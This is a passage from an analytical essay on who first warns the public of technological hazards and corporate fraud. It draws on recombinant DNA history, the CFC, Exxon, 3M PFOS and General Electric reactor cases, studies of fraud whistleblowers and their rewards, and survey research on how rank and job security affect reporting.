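Worried scientists invited a member of the Cambridge city council to watch Harvard's review of the plan. The council then stopped all such research in the city for three months and later adopted rules stricter than the NIH's. Not all academics supported this. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who had signed the moratorium letter, wrote "We need to be cloning now" and complained to his provost that the city prohibited work the NIH allowed.

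Yi finds that by the end of the decade, arguments about safety had largely given way to complaints about how patents and regulation were affecting competition and cooperation between laboratories, as Berg's account of commerce would predict. But scientists were also becoming less worried about the hazard for reasons unrelated to money. In 1977, experts examined the fear of an epidemic and dismissed it. Researchers also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium was less likely to make a working product from a stray piece of animal DNA. The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978.

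Berg thought money was the main reason talk of a ban ended in Congress. Grace quotes an interview in which he says that the founding of Genentech and its first stock issue "obliterated the concerns". The timing fits the founding but not the stock issue, since Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, almost two years after the NIH had started to relax the rules. The company's founding and early successes may have influenced Congress, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the reassuring science.

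### A broken rule in a university laboratory

The clearest case in these years of people keeping quiet about a breach of the safety rules comes from a university. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, San Francisco, began using the plasmid pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich did not know the difference. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February. Its scientists kept working with the bacteria for several weeks and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene before they destroyed the bacteria.

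The breach became known only because rumours led the university to investigate. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The laboratories were racing to clone insulin, and David Martin, another scientist at the university, blamed commerce for spoiling relations between colleagues.

This was a breach of procedure that hurt nobody, so it is weak evidence about how the same scientists would have treated a serious danger. But even though they worked for a public university and the rules were a condition of federal grants, they had a strong reason to keep quiet, because they might lose the race. Genentech had also put early investment money into insulin research in Boyer's own university laboratory, so the line between the university and the company was no longer clear.

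The strictest rules applied to natural DNA from animals, which might contain unknown genes. Genentech legally avoided these rules by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. Its bacteria made human insulin in 1978.

### How companies treated the safety rules

The NIH guidelines bound only scientists with federal money. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that companies obeyed them too, though many people had expected companies to ignore them. Berg thought companies were more careful than almost any university. Their factories stood among people's homes, and neighbours might have picketed if they had learned that a company was breaking the rules. Companies could also afford better containment than most university departments.

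This is what two organisers of the conference remembered about 40 years later, not a record of inspections. Scheffler's account, which draws on company and city archives, is more mixed. Genentech chose an industrial city partly to avoid communities that might demand regulation. Cetus, a company in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping the city would not enforce them.

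Companies near Boston came to prefer settled rules, even if they were strict. Biogen, which several university scientists had helped found, chose Cambridge in 1980 because it wanted to be near MIT and Harvard and because the city had already debated safety. It agreed to health monitoring and inspections but resisted an annual permit review, which might have closed a plant after the company had spent millions of dollars on it. The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard professor Mark Ptashne, tried Somerville first. The company told the city that left-wing radicals and attention-seeking politicians had caused the early fears about safety. A local alderman asked how the people of Somerville were supposed to feel if the research had frightened scientists five years earlier.

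The least worried scientists were probably more likely to found or join companies, which could make company scientists look complacent even if working for a company changed nobody's mind. Ptashne, who offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, defended the research against Cambridge's mayor in 1976, before he had a company. Janet Mertz, who had given up her own cloning experiment, left for England after her doctorate to study tumour viruses by other means, partly because genetic engineering troubled her.

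Following rules is also different from warning. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured about five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company assured the public that the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president sampled water from the sewers. Neither Yi nor Scheffler mentions a company scientist who publicly warned of a hazard at his or her own firm. But the hazard turned out to be so small that there may have been little to warn about, so cases where the danger was real would be a fairer test of whether company scientists speak up.

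### Four hazards from industry

In each of the following cases, the hazard came from something companies made or sold, and technically trained people said so in public or tried to. The cases differ in how much the companies knew and whether outsiders could find out.

| Hazard | What people in the company knew | First public warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer | No known document shows that the makers had recognised the danger before 1974 | Two university chemists, June 1974 | About six months after the chemists worked it out |
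| Fossil fuels and global warming | An Exxon scientist briefed senior managers in 1977 | Academics, by 1965 | None; the warning came 12 years before the briefing |
| PFOS, a persistent fluorinated chemical | 3M had strong hints in 1975 that it was in the public's blood, and firm evidence by 1997 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 3M, May 2000 | 25 years from the hints, three from the firm evidence |
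| General Electric's nuclear reactors | Engineers recognised a weakness in one design in 1975 | Outside critics by 1971 on reactor safety in general; three General Electric engineers in February 1976 drew public attention to this design | About a year for the engineers |

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they reacted with almost nothing. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, detected one of them in the air all over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his new postdoctoral researcher, Mario Molina, asked what would eventually happen to the gas. They realised that it would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of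 thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes out of the reactions unchanged. Ozone shields living things from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light.

Molina and Rowland reached this conclusion in December 1973 and published it in *Nature* the following June. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases, had invited the other makers to a meeting in 1972 on what became of the gases, and they had agreed to pay for research. The companies seem to have been slow to ask the right question, but there is no good evidence that they were hiding the answer. DuPont then disputed the theory for years and promised to stop production only if reputable evidence showed a hazard. It announced a phase-out in 1988, three years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

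The case supports the claim about academics but provides little evidence about company employees. Rowland and Molina needed no company secrets, since the chemistry was public and production figures were available. They also would have lost nothing if spray can sales had fallen.

**Exxon and the climate.** By 1965, academic scientists had warned President Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might change the climate markedly by the end of the century. James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told its senior managers much the same thing in 1977. In *Science* in 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with what later happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or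 take 0.04°C, about the same as in academic and government models.

The projections also had an average skill score of 72%, where 100% would be a perfect match with the observed warming. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Some of the projections in the company's documents were results its scientists reported from outside models, so the figures show that people at Exxon understood the science well, but not that they were ahead of everyone else.

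From the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists published some of their climate research in scientific journals. But in 1997 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. ExxonMobil has denied misleading anyone. The case is better evidence that a company can contradict its own scientists than that it stops them from publishing. The public also did not depend on Exxon's scientists for the first warning.

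The public depended much more on insiders in the case of 3M. In 1975 two university researchers, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, found an unexplained fluorine compound in samples from blood banks and asked 3M whether its products might be the source. A 3M employee recorded that the company had pleaded ignorance. Guy and Taves published their finding in 1976, but they couldn't identify the compound with certainty and didn't show that it was harmful. It was probably mostly PFOS, a PFAS chemical that 3M used to make its Scotchgard fabric protector. In 1997 a 3M chemist, Kris Hansen, found PFOS in blood from the general public, and the company reported the discovery to the EPA the next year.

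Richard Purdy, an environmental scientist at 3M, thought the company was still moving far too slowly. He resigned in March 1999 with a letter that called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB". PCBs are industrial chemicals that the United States had banned in the 1970s. He complained that 3M had told staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss the matter by email, because of how this might look in a lawsuit. He sent a copy of the letter to the EPA. Purdy had both quit and protested, but sending his letter to a regulator did not amount to a public warning. In May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and the EPA publicly explained its concerns about the chemical.

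University scientists knew part of this story 24 years before the public learned the rest. Their universities let them publish, but that was of limited use because they knew far less than 3M about what the compound was and what it did to animals.

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division on 2 February 1976 and testified to Congress later that month. Bridenbaugh had worked on the company's review of its Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material during an accident. In such an accident, steam rushes into a pool of water and condenses. Tests for a later model had shown that the steam would put forces on the structure that its designers had not allowed for. Bridenbaugh thought plants with the Mark I should shut down until engineers had dealt with the problem.

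General warnings about reactor safety were already familiar. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at MIT, had challenged the emergency cooling systems of American reactors in 1971. The engineers were therefore late to warn of reactor accidents in general, but early to warn of the weakness in this containment. They also had political reasons for resigning when they did, because they supported a proposal to restrict nuclear power that Californians were to vote on that June. Voters rejected the proposal. The engineers did more to make an existing warning credible than to start one, and they had to give up their jobs to do it.

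### Separating the employer from the secret and the product

The wartime scientists in Chicago worked in a laboratory that a university ran under contract to the Army, and Los Alamos had a similar arrangement with the University of California. Working in a university-run laboratory did not leave these scientists free to publish. Exxon's scientists worked for a company and published anyway. Secrecy can restrict scientists at any kind of employer, though companies impose it more often.

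Insiders can also find it hard to warn the public when their employer does not seek profit. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the agency stop accepting containments that used a pool of water to condense steam, as the Mark I did. A colleague found the idea attractive but feared it might end nuclear power. The public learned of this exchange only in 1978. The agency sold no reactors, but it had a duty to promote nuclear energy as well as regulate it. In February 1976 Robert Pollard, an engineer at the government agency that had taken over its regulatory work, resigned to criticise reactor safety because he thought he could not speak freely while he worked there.

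The effect of a scientist's type of employer is hard to separate from the effect of having a stake in the hazard. Rowland and Molina were academics with no stake in CFCs, while the scientists at 3M, Exxon and General Electric worked for companies whose products were in question, so comparing the two groups can't show which factor mattered. In the recombinant DNA case, the academics had a stake too. Berg postponed his own experiment, which shows that university scientists can act against their immediate interests, but the insulin laboratory in San Francisco, under more pressure from rivals, carried on. A good test would also need company scientists who found a hazard in another company's product, and none of these cases includes any.

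In the two-rate model, an apparent difference between employers can come from access to evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that company scientists are always equally reluctant to speak and give 0.05 public warnings a year about a hazard. When the evidence is open, academics give 0.5 a year, so the first warning takes 1.8 years on average and comes from an academic 91% of the time. If the company holds most of the evidence and the academics' rate drops to 0.01, the first warning takes almost 17 years on average and comes from a company scientist 83% of the time.

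The cases of CFCs and PFOS look roughly like these two situations. Both involved fluorinated compounds made by large chemical companies with a lot to lose, and university scientists trying to find out where those compounds ended up. Rowland and Molina could complete their argument from published chemistry, but Guy and Taves had to ask 3M what compound they had detected.

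## Who exposes corporate fraud first

Cases such as CFCs and PFOS show how a first warning came about, but they are too few to show how often it comes from insiders. Corporate fraud provides much larger samples, and nobody has a comparable record for technological hazards. When a fraud at a big company comes out, the share price falls, investors sue and reporters reconstruct what happened, so researchers can usually work out who exposed it.

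*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of this question, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one.

### How they chose the cases

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. Specialist law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a list of these suits is unlikely to miss a serious fraud at a large company, though it includes many weak claims. The researchers kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits about misconduct by outside agents such as underwriters, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 suits over optimistic forecasts that the company could not have known would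 turn out wrong, leaving 216.

The remaining 216 cases are still only alleged frauds. Directors' insurance does not pay if a court finds fraud, so the companies settled before a verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. Some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

To find out who set off each scandal, which is close to asking who warned first, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case. A research assistant and at least one author classified each case separately, and the authors reclassified every case a year later without looking at their earlier answers. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates they picked, so they probably found the right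 moment in most cases.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have reasons to stay hidden. The researchers credited them with exposing a fraud if bets against the company were unusually high in the three months before it came out. This raised their total from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous because heavy betting shows that somebody suspected trouble, but not that they told anyone.

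### No single group exposed most frauds

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of all 216 | Share of the 152 not exposed by management |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's management or board | 64 | 30% | |
| Employees | 26 | 12% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 10% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 10% | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 9% | 13% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 20 | 9% | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 7% | 11% |
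| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 5% | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 3% | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 2% | 3% |

Employees are usually said to have exposed 17% of the frauds, a figure that leaves out the 64 that management disclosed. A draft that Dyck and colleagues circulated in 2007 put the share at 19%, so both numbers are in use. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements hardly changes the employees' share but raises the media's to almost a quarter, presumably because reporters prefer big stories.

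Managers are project insiders too, and counting them means insiders were first in 90 of the 216 cases, or 42%. Adding auditors, who work for another firm but see the company's books, raises the share to 49%. However, most disclosures by management followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. A new chief executive who reveals a predecessor's false accounts is in a much safer position than Roger Boisjoly was at Morton Thiokol.

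The study may also undercount employees. It credited the media only when a story named no source, so an employee who secretly tipped off a reporter would not be counted. If employees were the source in all 20 media cases, they would account for 30% of the 152 cases instead of 17%.

Even 30% would be low considering how many employees must have known. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, employees knew about most of the 126 frauds that someone else outside management exposed first, and most of those employees stayed silent because they either did not think the matter serious enough or did not want to speak.

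### When the employer is the victim

Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. The survey covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Tips from employees therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds, twice employees' 12% share of the 216 US cases. External auditors uncovered at most 3% of the frauds in the survey.

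In 90% of these cases, though, someone had stolen or misused the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. The employer was the victim, so an employee who reported the fraud was helping the company rather than accusing it. Employees who did not use a formal channel such as a hotline most often told their direct supervisor. After discovering the fraud, organisations alerted the media in only 1% of cases, so almost all of these warnings stayed internal.

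The comparison is also rough because ACFE's members choose which cases to submit, and they can only submit frauds that somebody hired them to investigate. Still, the difference is what one would expect if employees often notice fraud and report it more readily when their employer wants to know.

### What people gain by exposing a fraud

Most people in the study of large US companies gained little by exposing a fraud. Auditors lost the client in half of the cases they exposed, compared with about 15% of the cases exposed by someone else outside the company. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. Journalists were the exception. Of the 17 whose careers the researchers could follow, 18% had moved to a better job a year later, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, and none had moved to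 a worse one, compared with 12% of those colleagues.

Employees usually find it hard to make money from what they know. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares but stopped when he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He then took his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got only a small consulting contract.

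Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. This reward matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in health care (41%) but only 19 of 135 in other industries (14%).

In the two-rate model, these shares mean that non-employees expose fraud at about six times the rate employees do in most industries, but at only 1.4 times the rate in health care. If non-employees expose fraud at the same rate in every industry, health-care employees do so at about four times the rate of employees elsewhere, and the average wait before a fraud is exposed is almost a third shorter in health care.

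The researchers considered other explanations for the difference. Employees might be more willing to report wrongdoing in sensitive, regulated industries, but other regulated industries showed no such effect. Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Companies with fewer layers did have more employee whistleblowers, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for this.

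Seven cases are still not many. The study also records reward suits at only four companies, and one executive, Donald McLendon, exposed two of them. More employees may also handle false bills than false accounts, a difference that the number of management layers would not capture. The comparison supports the idea that rewards matter, but it does not measure their effect precisely.

The evidence on access to information is weaker. In a statistical model covering ten types of exposer, a financial incentive raised a type's chance of exposing a fraud by 23 percentage points, and access to inside information raised it by 15. The effect of access disappeared when the model gave larger frauds more weight. The estimate also rests on comparing two types, employees and auditors, with the other eight. Those two exposed 28% of the 152 frauds, compared with the 20% expected if all ten types had exposed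 equal numbers. Dividing the other exposers into more or fewer types would change the 20% figure.

Job protection had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder for listed companies to dismiss employees who report fraud, yet employees exposed 18% of frauds before the act and 13% afterwards. The later figure is based on only 38 cases. Auditors, whose duties and legal risks had also grown, increased their share from 6% to 24%, which was bound to reduce other groups' shares.

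### Whether rewards produce weak cases

Critics argue that whistleblower rewards encourage employees to bring baseless claims and to go to the authorities without telling their employer. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had increased the financial incentive to sue in only some parts of the United States. The researchers compared courts that had to follow these decisions with courts that did not, which let them separate the effect of money from national trends.

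Courts where rewards had grown received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5% longer on average, it joined a slightly larger share of the cases, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly baseless, since the department should have disposed of baseless suits quickly. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have told their employer first.

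This is much better evidence than the health-care comparison, in which Dyck and colleagues also looked for weak suits. By their counts, 13 of 30 health-care suits (43%, although the paper gives 37%) failed their tests for a serious case, compared with 58% of suits in other industries. With only 30 health-care suits, the difference could be due to chance.

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to as many as 1,168 employees who had sued. According to the lawsuits, companies usually ignored the original complaint and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. More than a third of employees said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. This is close to what the earlier study found, but people suing their employer have reason to emphasise mistreatment.

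The whistleblowers' later careers went better than the earlier study suggests. Among 89 with profiles on a professional networking site, finding a new job took about a year on average, and 52% found one at least as good as the job they had left. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, whistleblowers' estimated annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of colleagues of the same sex and similar age and position. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

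This evidence probably understates the harm to whistleblowers. The income estimates use the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a salary but kept the house would appear to have lost nothing. People who never worked again are also less likely to keep a professional profile online. And an average reward of $140,000 doesn't help someone whose case recovers no money.

Rewards may also prevent fraud by making managers fear that their staff will report them. Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, described by Chicago Booth, linked the programme to a fall of 12% to 22% in the likelihood of accounting fraud. They inferred that likelihood from patterns in companies' accounts, so the estimate depends on how reliably those patterns indicate fraud. Any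 one informant is unlikely to be rewarded, since the SEC received more than 52,000 tips in the programme's first ten years and rewarded 214 people.

### The frauds that nobody exposed

Samples of fraud have missing cases too. As Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught".

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US companies, including Enron. When Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for old frauds. Reporters and short sellers were looking too.

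Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud was found at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients uncovered all of it there, then normal scrutiny uncovers one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some, normal scrutiny uncovers an even smaller share.

The real data gave almost the same answer, with a best estimate that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Different definitions of fraud gave results from 29% to 52%. The researchers concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate would overstate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were already less honest than other companies, but earlier studies found no more accounting corrections among them than among similar companies.

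If the 216 known cases were a third to a half of the total, employees were the first to expose only about 4% to 6% of all frauds at large companies. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with somewhat different definitions. It also leaves out frauds that stopped because an employee complained internally.

### How far a hazard resembles a fraud

Unlike fraud, which is illegal, has already happened and can be proved with documents, a technological hazard may be legal, disputed and still in the future. The results about fraud therefore apply best to cases like PFOS, where a company had evidence of harm that outsiders lacked. They suggest that many employees can know of such evidence for years without any of them telling the public, even when it concerns a crime.

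Data on corporate fraud are much less informative about recombinant DNA, because people who invent revenue know that it is false, whereas Paul Berg's laboratory had overlooked the danger in its own experiment. The data can show what keeps people from reporting a problem they know about, but they offer very little evidence on why people fail to notice one.

Rewards for reporting fraud are also hard to extend to warnings of danger. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of recovered money, so there has to be an offence, a loss and someone to sue. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone involves none of these. A government could pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, but it would have to decide which warnings deserved the money, perhaps decades before anyone knew whether they were right. The finding that larger rewards did not mainly attract weak cases depends on investigators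 and courts that could tell weak cases from strong ones. In 1974 nobody could have done that for warnings about recombinant DNA, and a panel that waited for the evidence would have paid nothing to the scientists who raised them.

Short sellers cannot replace technical insiders, because they can profit from a hazard only if it threatens a listed company's share price soon. This excludes hazards in a university laboratory or an army project.

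A hazard can become a fraud, however, if a company misleads investors about it. One of the 216 cases began with George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety problems at a Northeast Utilities nuclear plant. He appeared on the cover of *Time*, but he lost friends at work and said he would not do it again. Securities law could apply to that case because Northeast Utilities had shareholders. It could not have helped Leo Szilard, whose employer had none, or Pollack, who objected to something Berg had never tried to hide.

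## Career stage, job security and the personal cost of speaking

Most people who warn of a danger can expect no reward and may be punished, so whether they speak should depend partly on how much they could lose without serious harm. Common sense suggests two opposing predictions. One is that people speak when they are secure enough to withstand punishment, as are professors with tenure (a permanent post that a university can end only for serious cause), eminent scientists, the retired and the rich. The other is that students, new employees and people already planning to leave speak because they have little to lose.

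The risk a person takes by speaking is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of losing a year's work, a mid-career engineer has a 50% chance of losing six years' pay because few other companies need her skills, and a tenured professor has a 5% chance of losing a post worth ten years' pay. The student and the professor each risk half a year on average, while the engineer risks three years. On these figures, people in mid-career have the strongest reason to keep quiet, and they probably include most of the people who build any technology.

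Students who speak out may have a great deal at stake even though they have invested little in their careers so far, because a bad reference can follow them for forty years. Someone close to retirement has few years of pay left to lose. The people with the least to lose are probably those who could easily find equally good work elsewhere, whatever their age.

### Leaving and objecting

Being able to find other work makes it easier to object, but also easier to leave without objecting. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about a problem often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. He also argued that a believable threat to leave gives an objection more force, and that loyalty can keep critics inside long enough to be heard.

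Leaving also removes the employer's main punishment, dismissal. It may make a warning more convincing, because people seldom give up a salary over a danger they don't believe in. This probably helped the three engineers who resigned from General Electric in 1976 when they tried to draw attention to its reactors. But people who have left see no new evidence and can't argue at the next meeting. Some still can't speak freely, as Joseph Rotblat found when he left Los Alamos.

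### What surveys show about age and rank

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. In a passage quoted in Hai-Jew's *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, it suggests that older, longer-serving and more senior employees are more likely to have "the commitment and power" to speak up rather than leave.

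Their results partly support this. Senior employees were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing and to have done so. Older people said they were more willing to report, but too few studies compared age with actual reporting. Employees with longer service were more likely to have reported wrongdoing, although the result for intentions was different. The threat of retaliation made people less willing to report hypothetical wrongdoing but was unrelated to actual reporting.

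This last result is surprising if fear keeps people quiet. Personal characteristics and circumstances were generally more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they had done. In the two studies that measured both, intentions and actions had an average correlation of only 0.05, so what people said they would do barely predicted what they did.

### Why intentions were easier to predict

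Much of the difference may come from when researchers asked their questions. Bjørkelo and Bye point out in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* that studies of intentions usually measure people's fears before a hypothetical decision, or manipulate those fears experimentally. Studies of real reporting ask about fears afterwards, when experience may have changed them. In one survey of US federal employees, those who had reported outside their agency expected the most retaliation, followed by those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, those who had reported only internally, and those who had seen nothing. Some of the external reporters had presumably learned to expect retaliation by suffering it, and the survey can't show how afraid anyone was when deciding whether to report.

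The tiny correlation between intentions and actions has a similar weakness. One of the two studies asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who stole French fries or gave them away, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but the workers stated their intentions after they had acted. If a worker regretted reporting a theft and said they wouldn't do it again, that would have lowered the correlation. Bjørkelo and Bye found no study that asked people about their intentions first and then tracked who reported.

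Surveys of current staff also miss people who reported something and then left. In the meta-analysis, people who had reported wrongdoing were slightly more satisfied with their jobs than those who had kept quiet (a correlation of 0.19), although satisfaction was unrelated to the intention to report (−0.01). Perhaps satisfied employees speak up more, but the least satisfied reporters may have left before the survey. For the same reason, these surveys are a poor test of whether people who are about to leave are the most outspoken.

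A real decision about whether to report wrongdoing also brings doubts and fears that a hypothetical one doesn't. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, tried to measure the difference by surveying 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said what they would do. Just over 42% of the first group had reported it. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with about an 8 percentage point lower chance of reporting.

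Oelrich found that fear's coefficient was four times as large in real decisions (−0.32) as in imaginary ones (−0.08), but he scored the two differently. He scored real decisions as either 1 or 5, while people facing an imaginary case could choose any point from 1 to 5. When he counted only those who were very likely or very unlikely to report, fear had nearly the same effect in both groups. The study therefore gives good reason to think that fear matters in real decisions, contrary to the meta-analysis, but weaker reason to think that people underestimate its effect.

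Oelrich also found no effect of rank or length of service, and older people were more willing to report only when the case was hypothetical. His conclusion that power inside an organisation may not be decisive goes a little too far, because the analysis included only 215 people who had faced a real decision. For each step up in rank, the result is compatible with anything from a small decrease in the chance of reporting to an increase of about 8 percentage points.

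More recent work tries to explain why people who intend to speak up fail to do so. *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors* argues that employees think differently when they form an intention and when they act on it, so different parts of an organisation's ethics system matter at each point. Fear can also affect people before they decide whether to speak. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, suggest that an employee with ambiguous evidence may first consider how reporting could harm them, and look for proof only if reporting seems worthwhile. People in insecure jobs might then never find out how serious a hazard is.

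### Who reports, and to whom

The share of witnesses who report wrongdoing varies a great deal between surveys. Fischer and colleagues cite a survey at a military base in which 26% of those who saw wrongdoing reported it, and one of the Australian public sector in which 39% did. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, in which the rate was higher. There, 1,764 people had told someone with authority or someone outside the agency, such as a journalist, and 1,312 had told nobody. That is a rate of 57%, or 48% if the 601 people who told only friends, relatives, colleagues or an unspecified person are counted as not reporting.

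Dungan and colleagues found that moral concerns predicted whether people reported wrongdoing, even after controlling for conditions at work. People who cared more about treating others fairly were more likely to report, and those who cared more about loyalty to the organisation were less likely to. Job security therefore can't fully explain who reports, since two people with equally secure jobs may weigh fairness and loyalty differently.

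In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, a review of earlier research, Vadera, Aguilera and Caza found fairly consistently that people who reported wrongdoing tended to have higher rank, pay and education. Results for age and length of service were mixed. Some studies found that older people reported more, one from China found that they reported less to their own organisation, and others found no difference.

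This is roughly what one would expect if both the newest and the most secure people speak more than those in the middle. A correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, so a U-shaped relationship can produce a positive, negative or zero correlation depending on how many young and old people are in the sample. One study in the review tested for a curve, though in commitment to the organisation rather than length of service. Among 613 management accountants, the moderately committed were the most willing to report. This upside-down U counts against the idea that people with the weakest ties to an employer are the readiest to speak.

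The evidence on young employees counts against it too. Stansbury and Victor (2009), in *Whistle-Blowing Among Young Employees*, used a 2003 US survey and found that people who were both young and new to their organisation were substantially less likely than others to report misconduct to an authority. They suspected this was because newcomers felt less informal pressure from colleagues to do the right thing. Newcomers did feel less pressure, and people who felt more were more likely to report, but this mostly failed to explain the gap. Only 314 of the 1,417 people surveyed had seen any misconduct, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

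Vadera and colleagues conclude that, overall, long-serving employees tend to report internally, while newcomers are more inclined to report outside the organization. Newcomers may not know the internal channels, and they have less standing with the people who run them. However, several studies found no such difference, and one that did used 63 court cases about wrongful dismissal, so it could include only people who had lost their jobs and gone to court.

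Even so, the distinction between internal and public warnings could reconcile the two predictions, because security might produce more internal warnings and weak ties more public ones. Surveys that combine the two kinds mostly measure internal warnings, which are far more common. In one large federal survey, more than 78% of employees who reported something told their immediate supervisor. A finding that senior people report more is therefore weak evidence of who is likely to warn the public first.

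It is also unclear whether senior people report more because they are safer. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* describes a theory of power in which more powerful whistleblowers face less threat of retaliation. But managers may also report because it is part of their job. Vadera and colleagues found that people who see reporting as their responsibility are consistently more likely to do it, and Bjørkelo and Bye cite a study in which union and safety representatives reported more than other employees. They also describe research in which a person's sense of having leverage in the situation predicted reporting better than a generally proactive personality did, so senior people may speak because they expect someone to listen.

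### Whether tenure makes academics outspoken

Universities often defend tenure by arguing that it lets scholars say unpopular things. In *Is tenure justified?* (2006), Stephen Ceci, Wendy Williams and Katrin Mueller-Johnson asked 1,004 academics at top-ranked institutions how colleagues would respond to dilemmas about teaching, research and wrongdoing. Respondents thought full professors more likely to report wrongdoing than lower-ranking academics, including associate professors who already had tenure. They considered promotion to full professor a better predictor of speaking up than tenure.

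This makes sense if academics fear their colleagues more than dismissal. An associate professor with a permanent post still needs colleagues' votes for promotion, their favourable grant reviews and their goodwill. But the study recorded what academics believed about one another, which may be no more reliable than what employees say they would do. Respondents also expected others to be bolder than themselves. To find out how tenure affects willingness to speak, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they received it, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of tenure from those of age and growing reputation.

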